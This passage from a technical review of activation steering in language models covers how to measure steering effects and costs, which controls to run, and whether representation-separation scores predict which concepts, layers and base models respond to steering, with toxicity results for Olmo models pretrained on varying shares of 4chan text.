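Inference-time intervention steers only *K* selected heads, which should reduce side effects. But the total steering strength grows with *K* even when α is fixed, and the choice of heads depends on how well probes work in that model. Difference-of-means steering at one layer is therefore a simpler default for comparing base models, although Li, Chen and colleagues used inference-time intervention in their toxicity experiments.

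### Outcomes that suit a base model

Refusal rates are hard to interpret for a base model because it may continue a request with more requests. Two other outcomes can be measured just by having the model continue text.

The first measure is the change in rated toxicity. The researcher samples several continuations of each prompt with and without steering, has a separate classifier rate them from 0 to 1, and takes the difference between the two average ratings. The prompts should sometimes lead to toxic text without steering, because otherwise there is no toxicity to reduce.

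The second is the change in log-odds between a harmful completion *T* and a harmless completion *C* of the same prompt *x*:

*m* = ln *p*(*T* | *x*) − ln *p*(*C* | *x*)

For example, the prompt might be "The cashier gave Tom too much change, so he", with the completions "kept it" and "returned it". If steering changes their probabilities from 2% and 4% to 3% and 3%, *m* rises from −0.69 to 0. This measure needs no sampling and detects shifts too small to alter the generated text. However, *m* can also rise when both completions become extremely unlikely because the output is becoming incoherent.

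An even simpler measure is the change in the probability of one word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered the base model Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 had no effect. A direction for "dangerous" versus "safe" raised the probability of its target word by at most 0.001 at any layer. This may mean that steering works poorly for harm, or only that the model rarely completes those prompts with either word.

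Tan, Chanin and colleagues summarise the effect over a range of strengths. They gave two chat models questions with two answer options and computed *m* for the option that shows the behaviour. They then averaged *m* over the questions at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line:

*s* = Σ(α − ᾱ)(*m*(α) − *m̄*) / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ and *m̄* are averages over the seven strengths. In this invented example, the slope is 1.0, so each unit of α multiplies the odds of the behaviour by about 2.7:

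| α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in *m* | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Fitting only the middle three points would give a slope of 1.2, so the range of strengths has to be the same for every model. For a base model, the researcher can replace the answer options with two ordinary completions and keep the rest of the calculation. This also avoids a bias that Tan, Chanin and colleagues found, in which some vectors steered more easily towards "A" than "B", or the reverse, even though the training data were balanced.

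A straight line describes the effect of steering poorly at high strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of a concept appearing in the text follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured a contrast similar to *m*, such as words about Paris against words about Tokyo, in Qwen3 base models. The contrast rose with strength at first but fell once steering began to degrade the output.

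### Units for the size of the push

The modules in each layer rescale the residual stream before taking it as input, so adding a vector of length 10 has a larger effect when the stream has a length of 50 than when it has a length of 500. In five Qwen3 base models, Wu and colleagues found that unscaled concept vectors were 12% to 27% as long as a typical activation, and this percentage had no clear relation to model size.

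One remedy is to measure the push in class gaps, where one class gap is the length of *v*. With an unscaled difference of means, α = 1 moves a text by one class gap, so the multipliers used by Tan, Chanin and colleagues are already in this unit. A second remedy is to express the push as a fraction of the typical activation length. The two units can rank models differently. In the next example, the log-odds change by 0.10 per unit of vector length in model A and by 0.04 in model B.

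| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical activation length | 50 | 200 |
| Class gap | 12 | 24 |
| Effect of a vector of length 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Effect of one class gap | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Effect of 10% of the typical length | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Model A is more steerable than model B when the push is measured by raw length or by class gap, but less steerable when it is measured as a fraction of activation length. Using the class gap helps show what happens when a model represents a harmless text as it would a harmful one. But it is a bad unit for testing whether separation predicts steering, because a model with a wider gap gets a longer push, and that alone could produce a correlation.

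Measuring the push as a fraction of the activation's length avoids this problem, but outlier dimensions can inflate that length. If one dimension has a value of 8,000 and all the others together have a length of 100, a 10% push has a length of about 800, eight times that of everything except the outlier. In such a model, it is safer to measure the push in standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction, as in inference-time intervention.

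Activation length also varies within a model. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that lengths varied much more between prompts in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen models, where they were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* therefore scales the push to each activation's length, so every token receives the same relative change.

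Wu and colleagues show how much the conclusions can depend on such choices. Steering appeared to grow steadily stronger from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest when they used unscaled vectors, a fixed layer and the probability of the first target token as the outcome. When they instead used relative strengths, a log-probability contrast, and a layer and strength chosen on separate concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes zero.

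Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend was an artefact and that correcting any one of the three choices removes it. The evidence for this is weak. When they changed only the outcome, the estimated slope was 0.22, lower than after all three corrections, and neither estimate differed clearly from zero. As they acknowledge, five models are too few to distinguish a moderate trend from none. The effect of the layer is clearer. When they steered at two thirds of the network's depth with a fixed strength, 25–88% of concepts passed their steering tests, depending on the model. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, 71–100% passed, and the chosen layer was always about 80% of the way through the network.

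### Controls

Adding a large enough vector in any direction changes the output, so the researcher should repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. Some studies also test a direction at right angles to *v*. This adds little if that direction is otherwise random, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions is already nearly at right angles to *v*, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

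*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used two more demanding controls in four instruction-tuned models. One recomputed the difference of means after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. The other scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. The real directions shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while both controls and ordinary random directions produced shifts near zero.

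None of these controls can show that a harm direction is about harm rather than, say, rudeness. To test that, the researcher needs to steer with a rudeness direction of the same length and check that it has less effect than the harm direction on harmful completions that aren't rude.

The effect should be measured on prompts that were not used to find the direction or to choose the layer and strength. In Raj's study, this made little difference to the average effect, which was 12.5 points on the prompts used for selection and 12.4 on new ones.

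Steering in both directions helps show whether a vector controls harmfulness or just damages the text. If pushing towards harm and pushing away from it both lower rated toxicity, that is probably because the text has become less coherent. When Raj had models write free text, steering for sycophancy worked as intended, with average ratings out of 4 of 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering for hallucination had a similar effect in both directions, raising the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08, even though the vectors had been chosen because they worked on two-option questions.

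Averages also hide inputs that move the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues computed a slope for each input and found that in several of their 40 datasets almost half the slopes were negative. The share of negative slopes is easy to interpret for log-odds because they involve no sampling. For rated toxicity, chance differences between samples would make about half the prompts move the wrong way even if steering did nothing, so the share should be compared with that for random directions.

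### An example with correctness

Cho and colleagues used several of these controls to steer six instruction-tuned models towards correct answers. They found a direction using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 617. They set the vector's length to 5% of the average activation length and varied α from −5 to 5, so the strongest push was a quarter of the average activation length. They counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones.

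In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at α = −5 and 52% at α = 5. The table gives the fall in the error rate between the two extremes, in percentage points:

| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
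| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The learned direction lowered the error rate in all six models, by an average of 6.8 points, while the controls' average effect was close to zero. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction affects the answers. The results for individual models are less certain. Treating the answers at the two extremes as independent gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, as large as the effect in Gemma.

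Cho and colleagues also report specificity, the effect of the learned direction minus that of the orthogonal one. Gemma's specificity is 7.3 points, but most of that comes from the orthogonal control having the opposite effect. Averaging over many random directions would make this figure more reliable. Raj drew 20 of each kind, whereas Cho and colleagues describe one. The error rates also don't show how many answers got worse. A net improvement of 9 points could mean that 9% of answers improved and none got worse, or that 30% improved and 21% got worse.

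### The cost of steering

Steering can lower toxicity by making the model write nonsense, so every effect needs a measure of cost beside it. The most natural one for a base model is language-modelling loss, the average of −ln *p* for the actual next token in ordinary text. Li, Patel and colleagues measured this on web text, along with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered predictions *p*′ and the original predictions *p*:

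KL = Σ *p*′(*w*) ln(*p*′(*w*) / *p*(*w*)), summed over all possible next tokens *w*

The KL divergence is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. The side effects of steering away from harm should be measured on harmless text, because successful steering ought to make harmful text harder to predict.

The researcher should also check generated text for repetition and have people or another model rate its coherence, because loss on existing text doesn't show what happens when the model continues from its own steered output. In Raj's free-text test, 12 of 288 sets of three responses included one that didn't end within 4,096 tokens. All of these unfinished responses came from steered versions of Llama 3.1.

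Billa combines effect and cost in one number by dividing the rise in the target word's probability by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. These are some of the results for the base model Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Vector length | Rise in probability | KL on unrelated prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 57.8 | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 |
| Europe or Asia | 112.5 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
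| Even or odd | 13.9 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

Steering for even and odd numbers has almost no effect, yet by this ratio it is as efficient as steering for continents. For small pushes, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength doubles the ratio. Short vectors therefore look efficient simply because they are short. Vector length varied widely in Billa's experiment, and its rank correlation with the KL divergence was 0.96.

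### Comparing whole curves

It is fairer to steer each model at many strengths and plot the effect against the cost. In this invented example, perplexity is the exponential of the language-modelling loss:

| Push, as a share of activation length | Fall in toxicity, model A | Rise in perplexity, model A | Fall in toxicity, model B | Rise in perplexity, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
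| 10% | 0.07 | 3% | 0.05 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.12 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.11 | 40% | 0.18 | 10% |

Model B is more steerable than model A when the two are compared at the same rise in perplexity. At a 3% rise, toxicity falls by 0.12 in B and 0.07 in A, and B also does better at 1% and 10%. Model A looks more steerable when both are instead given a push of 10%. Plotting the fall in toxicity against the rise in perplexity also makes the unit of strength much less important, because changing the unit only relabels the points along a curve. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on how large a rise in perplexity is acceptable, and the researcher should say so.

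Raj applied this idea by choosing the steering strength with the largest effect that kept drops in score on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit, then testing it on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, only 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign could be steered at all, and 9 of those kept both their effect and their capabilities on the new data. With a limit of three points, 40 combinations kept both, and with five points, 43 did.

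The count for the one-point budget is low partly because of a strict rule that the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the budget. If steering changed 5% of 1,500 answers, improving as many as it worsened, the lower end would be about one point below zero even with no real loss.

A budget also doesn't limit losses on measures it leaves out. With the three-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although only 14 of the 56 individual falls were clearly larger than noise.

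## Whether separation scores predict steering effects

Steering experiments need much more compute than separation scores, because the researcher has to rerun the model for every layer and steering strength. A score that predicted the effect of steering would save most of that work. It might predict which concepts steering works for, which layer is best, or which of several models responds most. Each prediction needs its own evidence. Researchers have a fair amount for concepts and layers, mostly from post-trained models, but very little for comparing models, which is the prediction needed to rank base models.

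### Which concepts steering works for

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the largest test, on six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions: 26 on personality and opinions, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety. They computed the difference of means and the separation scores from half of each set, reading activations at the last token of an answer. They measured the steerability slope on the other half. This slope is how fast the model's preference for one answer rises with steering strength. The table gives the correlations between each score and the slope. The last two columns pool the six models.

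| Separation score | Within each model | Between datasets, controlling for layer | Between layers, controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise separation | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment of pair differences | 0.63–0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

On the safety questions, where the model chooses between a safe and an unsafe answer, the signal-to-noise correlations were 0.77–0.90, but they were calculated from only seven datasets.

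The study treats each dataset at each layer as one observation. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so its confidence intervals are too narrow. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest signal-to-noise correlation, the interval is 0.65–0.74. If only the 38 datasets count as independent, it widens to about 0.48–0.83, which is still far from zero.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and a single layer. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets with a higher d-prime along the difference of means, or with better aligned pair differences. It moved 9.5–22.5% of questions the wrong way on the six most steerable datasets, depending on the format of the training prompts, and about half on the six least steerable.

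However, raising the alignment score didn't improve steering. The thesis compared seven formats for the training prompts. Some put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before every question, which made the pair differences point in much more consistent directions, but no format steered clearly better than the others. The likely reason is that all the positive prompts shared one instruction and all the negative prompts shared its opposite, so part of the difference between the classes was just the difference between the instructions. A separation score can therefore rank concepts only if the researcher builds all the text sets the same way.

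### Longer vectors and better directions

These correlations may arise partly because well-separated concepts get longer steering vectors, since both studies use unnormalized vectors with the same multipliers for every dataset. Suppose the pair differences in two datasets all have a length of 10, and their average cosine with the difference of means is 0.6 in the first dataset and 0.3 in the second. The difference of means then has a length of 6 in the first and 3 in the second. At the same multiplier, steering changes the activations twice as much with the first vector, so it could have twice the effect even if both directions worked equally well at the same length.

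Bhattarai and Alhanai also correlated the squared length of the vector alone with steerability, on the personality and opinion datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation was 0.60–0.72 for length alone, compared with 0.58–0.81 for the full signal-to-noise score. In the two Llama models, it was only −0.03 and 0.12 for length alone, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full score. The Llama results seem to count against the explanation, but the figures pool all layers, which could hide a relationship within each layer. Activations usually get longer with depth, and these Llama models responded most to steering around layers 12 and 13, so late layers combine long vectors with weaker effects. Steering every dataset at one layer with vectors of equal length would test the explanation directly.

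Another explanation, from Bhattarai and Alhanai, is that separation tracks how accurately the difference of means recovers the model's true direction for the concept. They tested this on artificial activations built from many random features, one of which they designated as the true direction. The signal-to-noise score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, compared with 0.43 for manifold capacity.

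Sampling error alone would produce much of this result. If *S* is the signal-to-noise separation of the underlying classes and the researcher has *n* independent texts per class, the cosine is about

√(*nS* / (1 + *nS*))

With *S* at 0.01, the formula gives 0.71 for 100 texts per class and 0.89 for 400. The mechanism is plausible in real models too, so more texts may make up for a low score. But the formula assumes that the class averages differ only along the true direction. If the classes also differ in style, adding texts only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

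### A study that found no relationship

The main evidence against these findings comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025). Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B, probably in its instruction-tuned version, towards 50 behaviours, including deception, extraversion and talking like Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and the average rating was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance can't explain the gap between this result and correlations of 0.69 or more.

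The difference probably comes from what Bas and Novak measured. They describe separation in one place as the mean difference between activations and in another as the difference in "trait expression" between the positive and negative examples. Their regression line helps to decide which they used. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the outcome's standard deviation and divided by the predictor's. They report a slope of −0.055, so the standard deviation of their separation measure must have been about 0.8 times that of the ratings. That is unsurprising if separation was also a difference between ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, but it would be a coincidence if separation was a distance between activations.

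If this reading is right, the study tested whether prompts that bring out a behaviour strongly also produce vectors that steer strongly. That question isn't about separation in activation space.

If separation was instead the raw distance between activations, the study did not divide by the spread, which is the step that makes distances comparable. Its result is close to the −0.03 that Bhattarai and Alhanai found for raw length in the same model, but the match may be accidental. Their figure pools all layers, while Bas and Novak used only one, and the rank correlation for raw length was 0.49.

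The outcome measures also differ, because Bas and Novak used the rating after steering rather than the change from the unsteered model. If steering raises agreeableness from 85 to 90 and pirate talk from 5 to 60, agreeableness has the higher final rating even though steering changed pirate talk far more. They also steered with 1 to 20 times the vector, compared with −1.5 to 1.5 times in the thesis. At the high end, the answers became almost incoherent, so a behaviour could get a low rating because the steering was too strong.

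The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Normalised separation predicts which concepts respond to steering on multiple-choice questions, at least when longer vectors also steer more strongly. It is still unknown whether it predicts which behaviours respond in free text, because the one study that tried to predict this used a different measure.

### Decodable and usable information

Information about a concept is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is usable for a given method and outcome if changing the activations along the concept's direction changes that outcome as intended. Decodable information can be unusable because later layers don't use the direction, or because the direction raises the probability of words other than the ones the researcher is measuring.

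Billa proposes a score meant to detect usable information. It relies on the fact that every layer's activations have the same number of dimensions as the final ones, so the network's output step can read them directly. The procedure, known as the logit lens, takes the activations *h* at the end of a prompt, applies the network's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by *W*, the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. Linear accessibility at a layer is then

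*A* = the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token in *W* · norm(*h*) is the correct next token

For example, a prompt that should be completed with "Europe" counts as a success at layer 22 if "Europe" already has the highest score there. The method needs no training, and its chance level is almost zero because the correct token has to outscore every other token in the vocabulary.

Billa calculated this score for 24 pairs of words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold", in five models, which all appear to be base models. For each pair, Billa compared the highest score at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability from difference-of-means steering. The rank correlations between the two were 0.86–0.91.

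This works because each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of an added vector reaches the output unchanged. If *W* maps that vector onto the target word, steering makes the word more likely. One exception was the pair "even" and "odd", which had a moderate linear accessibility of 0.27, but steering had almost no effect on it. When Billa passed the steering vector itself through the output step, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than the target.

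Several results weaken the case for linear accessibility as a general predictor:

- Many pairs scored near zero on both measures. Among pairs with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed at 0.84 or above in the other three models.
- Before Billa standardised the prompts and the number of possible answers, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18 and not significant.
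- Vector length is a rival explanation here too. Billa lists lengths for ten concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Their rank correlation with the steering effect is 0.68, compared with 0.55 for linear accessibility on the same ten.

The score also fits the outcome unusually closely because both concern the probability of one particular word. Harmful text has no single target word. The word pair in the study closest to harmful versus harmless, "dangerous" and "safe", had an accessibility of zero in Gemma-2-2B, consistent with the negligible steering effect reported earlier.

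A medical study gives a clearer example of decodable information that steering couldn't use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes a kind of failure on medical questions that a probe detected with an accuracy above 0.8. Steering guided by the probe lowered the model's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, and none of these changes was significant. The study adapts Billa's framework to explain why steering didn't help, and treats a logit-lens accuracy of 0.59 as low. That makes sense only if 0.59 comes from a two-way choice, where guessing scores 0.5. On Billa's scale, 0.59 would be among the highest scores, so the adapted measure is not the one Billa validated.

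Even when a concept is usable, the direction that detects it best may not be the best one to add. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their three models with directions ranging from a regularised Fisher discriminant to the difference of means. They adjusted the strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so longer vectors had no advantage. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for probing. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of means by 27–56%, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

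The earlier example with harm and formality suggests why. Subtracting the formality measurement helps a probe by cancelling noise, but adding the same discriminant to the activations lowers formality, and harmful texts don't differ from harmless ones in that way.

D-prime along the difference of means is therefore the score most relevant to steering, even though d-prime along a Fisher discriminant better measures what the model represents. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives weak evidence for its claim that separation predicts steering whichever direction one uses. Across the 36 datasets, d-prime along the discriminant had no significant correlation with d-prime along the difference of means. The thesis also computed both scores on the training activations, which are 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, so some flat boundary could separate them under any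 labels.

### Which layer to steer

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether d-prime can replace a search over layers. They steered three post-trained models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on five behaviours from multiple-choice tests. A full search covered 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d-prime took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the improvement achieved at the best layer. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and gave 97%.

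These medians conceal some clear failures. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the behaviour:

| Model and behaviour | No steering | Layer with highest d-prime | Best of top three | Best layer in full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, preferring immediate rewards | 24 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemma, hallucination | 32 | 72 | 76 | 96 |
| Llama, hallucination | 36 | 48 | 66 | 80 |
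| Llama, sycophancy | 86 | 82 | 82 | 88 |

Each percentage comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points are noise, but the shortfalls for hallucination are too large to be noise. The 97% is also easier to reach than the 83%, because the best of any three layers will usually beat a single layer. A comparison with three evenly spaced layers would help researchers judge how much d-prime contributes.

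The result is still useful, partly because the objection about vector length applies less to it. Hundia and colleagues used validation questions to choose the best steering strength for each layer, so a layer with a short vector could use a larger multiplier. The method also worked on free text, where the top three layers achieved a median of 90–100% of the best improvement, depending on the tokens used to build the vector. It was harder to predict which individual answers steering would change. A text's position along the steering direction helped on multiple-choice questions with a high d-prime, but not consistently in free text.

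Billa found that ordinary probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. For arithmetic, the gap was much smaller, at 0.113 compared with 0.130.

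Linear accessibility predicted steering effects much better. Its rank correlation with the steering effect across layers was between 0.63 and 0.92. Steering at the layer with the highest score, excluding the final layer, achieved at least 99.6% of the best effect for all five groups of concepts, but always steering at the second-to-last layer achieved 79–100% of it. Both accessibility and the effect on the next word grow with depth, and after Billa controlled for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51. Accessibility therefore adds some information beyond the simple rule of steering late, but part of its raw correlation with the steering effect comes from depth.

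D-prime might predict steering effects where probe accuracy fails to, because it keeps rising after accuracy reaches its maximum and because Hundia and colleagues measured it along the same direction they added. They also left out the first ten layers, where Billa's probes were most misleading. D-prime might do worse in a search that included those layers, especially if the classes differ in wording that early layers can detect.

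Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, compared probe accuracy with steering effects outside language models. They probed three speech recognition systems for speakers' sex, age and accent, then steered recordings from groups with more transcription errors towards groups with fewer. In Whisper, the probe for sex was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23, and the rank correlation between accuracy and steering benefit across layers was about zero. In HuBERT, the probe for age was most accurate at layer 13, steering helped most at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64.

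The Whisper result is weak evidence because no intervention in the follow-up tests reduced the error rate by more than 0.7 percentage points, so noise could easily reorder the layers. Bourrel and colleagues also measured transcription errors, and there is no strong reason to expect that making a probe more likely to label a voice female would reduce them. Their Wav2Vec2 result clearly separates decodable from usable information. Steering raised the share of male voices that the next layer's probe labelled female from 8% to 99.9%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. A change in a probe's score is therefore not evidence that steering has improved the model's behaviour.

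### Which model responds most

The correlations for concepts and layers say little about differences between models. In this invented example, d-prime correctly ranks the concepts within each model but ranks the two models the wrong way round:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, d-prime | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model A, steerability | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Model B, d-prime | 4 | 5 | 6 |
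| Model B, steerability | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Billa's results suggest that much of what a score measures depends on the concept rather than the model. Linear accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well as Llama's own scores did, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 respectively.

Billa's data also allow a small comparison between base models. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, average accessibility rose with every increase in size. The average steering effect didn't follow the same order:

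| Pythia model | Average linear accessibility | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 0.037 |

The rank correlation is 0.4, which five models can't distinguish from zero. The second-smallest model had the largest average effect.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked in instruction-tuned models for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In three models, they then removed the direction at every layer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

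| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in switches, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects the model's behaviour, and that statistical significance does not. The point about significance is a useful warning, because the smallest model's direction clearly beat shuffled labels but had no detectable effect.

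Testing the first half requires more than three models. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so the smaller model may have a real effect that the experiment missed. The Llama result is firmer, since its interval excludes a fall as large as 4.8 points. But Llama also differs from the Qwen models in its training data and design, so its lower AUROC may not explain the result. Removing a direction also tests whether the model's behavior depends on it, which is different from testing whether adding it can change that behavior.

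Steering effects are hard to compare fairly across models. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that steering methods behave differently in seemingly similar models. It tested whether a second stage of pretraining could explain this and found no significant difference between OLMo checkpoints from before and after that stage. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) followed two 7-billion-parameter models through training and found that different concepts became steerable at different times. The steering strength with the clearest effect was about 10 in one model family and 3 in the other, so comparing them at a single strength would have favoured one of them.

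The result for a base model can also depend on which behavioural test is used. In *AntiPaSTO* (2026), OLMo-3 base models scored 0.0 for steerability, possibly because they couldn't follow the test's instructions. Two post-trained versions scored 0.3 and 6.4. Continuations and log-odds are better measures of steering in base models, because a test that requires instruction-following can't show whether the model's activations contain a usable direction.

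There is hardly any direct evidence on whether separation scores predict steering effects for harm in base models. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested instruction-tuned models on their safety questions, and Billa's base-model results mostly concern words such as "Europe" and "metal". A researcher can reasonably use d-prime along the difference of means to shortlist layers in one base model, then steer at several of them to check. There is no comparable support for using d-prime to predict which of two base models will respond more to steering.

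A proper test would require scoring and steering many base models on the same harmful and harmless texts, and measuring steering strength in a unit that doesn't depend on the gap between the two classes. It would also need scores for unrelated concepts, to check whether separation of harm predicts anything beyond the model's general quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7 between separation scores and steering effects, a study would need about 14 independently trained models, or about 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

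## Testing separation scores against behaviour after post-training

Steering changes a model only while it runs, but the alignability hypothesis also covers post-training, which changes the weights. Testing the hypothesis for post-training requires giving the same post-training to several base models that differ in how distinctly they represent harm. Two groups have pretrained sets of models that come close to this. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in the training data, and Sam and colleagues varied when they added safety data.

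### Toxic text in pretraining

In Li and colleagues' toy transformer, rare features overlapped most with others, so filtering toxic text out of a real corpus might leave a model's representation of toxicity overlapping with unrelated concepts. But Li and colleagues never steered or fine-tuned the transformer, so their experiment can't show whether less overlap makes a model easier to align.

For the main experiment, they pretrained 12 models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Posts from the forum 4chan made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, with two training runs for each share. General ability barely changed with the share of 4chan posts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, checkpoints with equal amounts of training scored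 between 31.2% and 32.8%. This is a strength of the design, because differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the later results.

There is much less evidence on separability. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each of the 384 attention heads, using 8,960 ToxiGen statements, but compared only the two extreme mixtures, with no 4chan data and with 25%. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). They probed only one model of each kind, so the interval can't reflect how much accuracy varies between pretraining runs. Probing the second run of each mixture would have shown this variation.

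The average over all heads also matters less than the accuracy of the best heads, since inference-time intervention steers only those. The model with 4chan data had more heads with high accuracy, which is better evidence for the hypothesis than the one-point difference in the average. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model with 4chan data, but chance could easily produce that difference.

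### Steering and post-training the Olmo models

Li and colleagues then steered 30 heads in each model at three strengths. They took 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic classifier rated the continuations from 0 to 100.

| 4chan data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Language-modelling loss |
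|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic at every steering strength. However, the same strength also raised its loss more, so comparing the models at equal loss is fairer. At a loss of 2.85, interpolating between the clean model's rows gives a toxicity of about 21 on ToxiGen, compared with 8 for the model with 4chan data. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two are nearly equal, at 14.7 and 14.3. At a loss of 2.65, the model with 4chan data is less toxic on both sets, by about 18 points on ToxiGen and 4 on RealToxicityPrompts. The gap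 may be larger on ToxiGen because the probes that picked out toxicity were fitted on ToxiGen statements.

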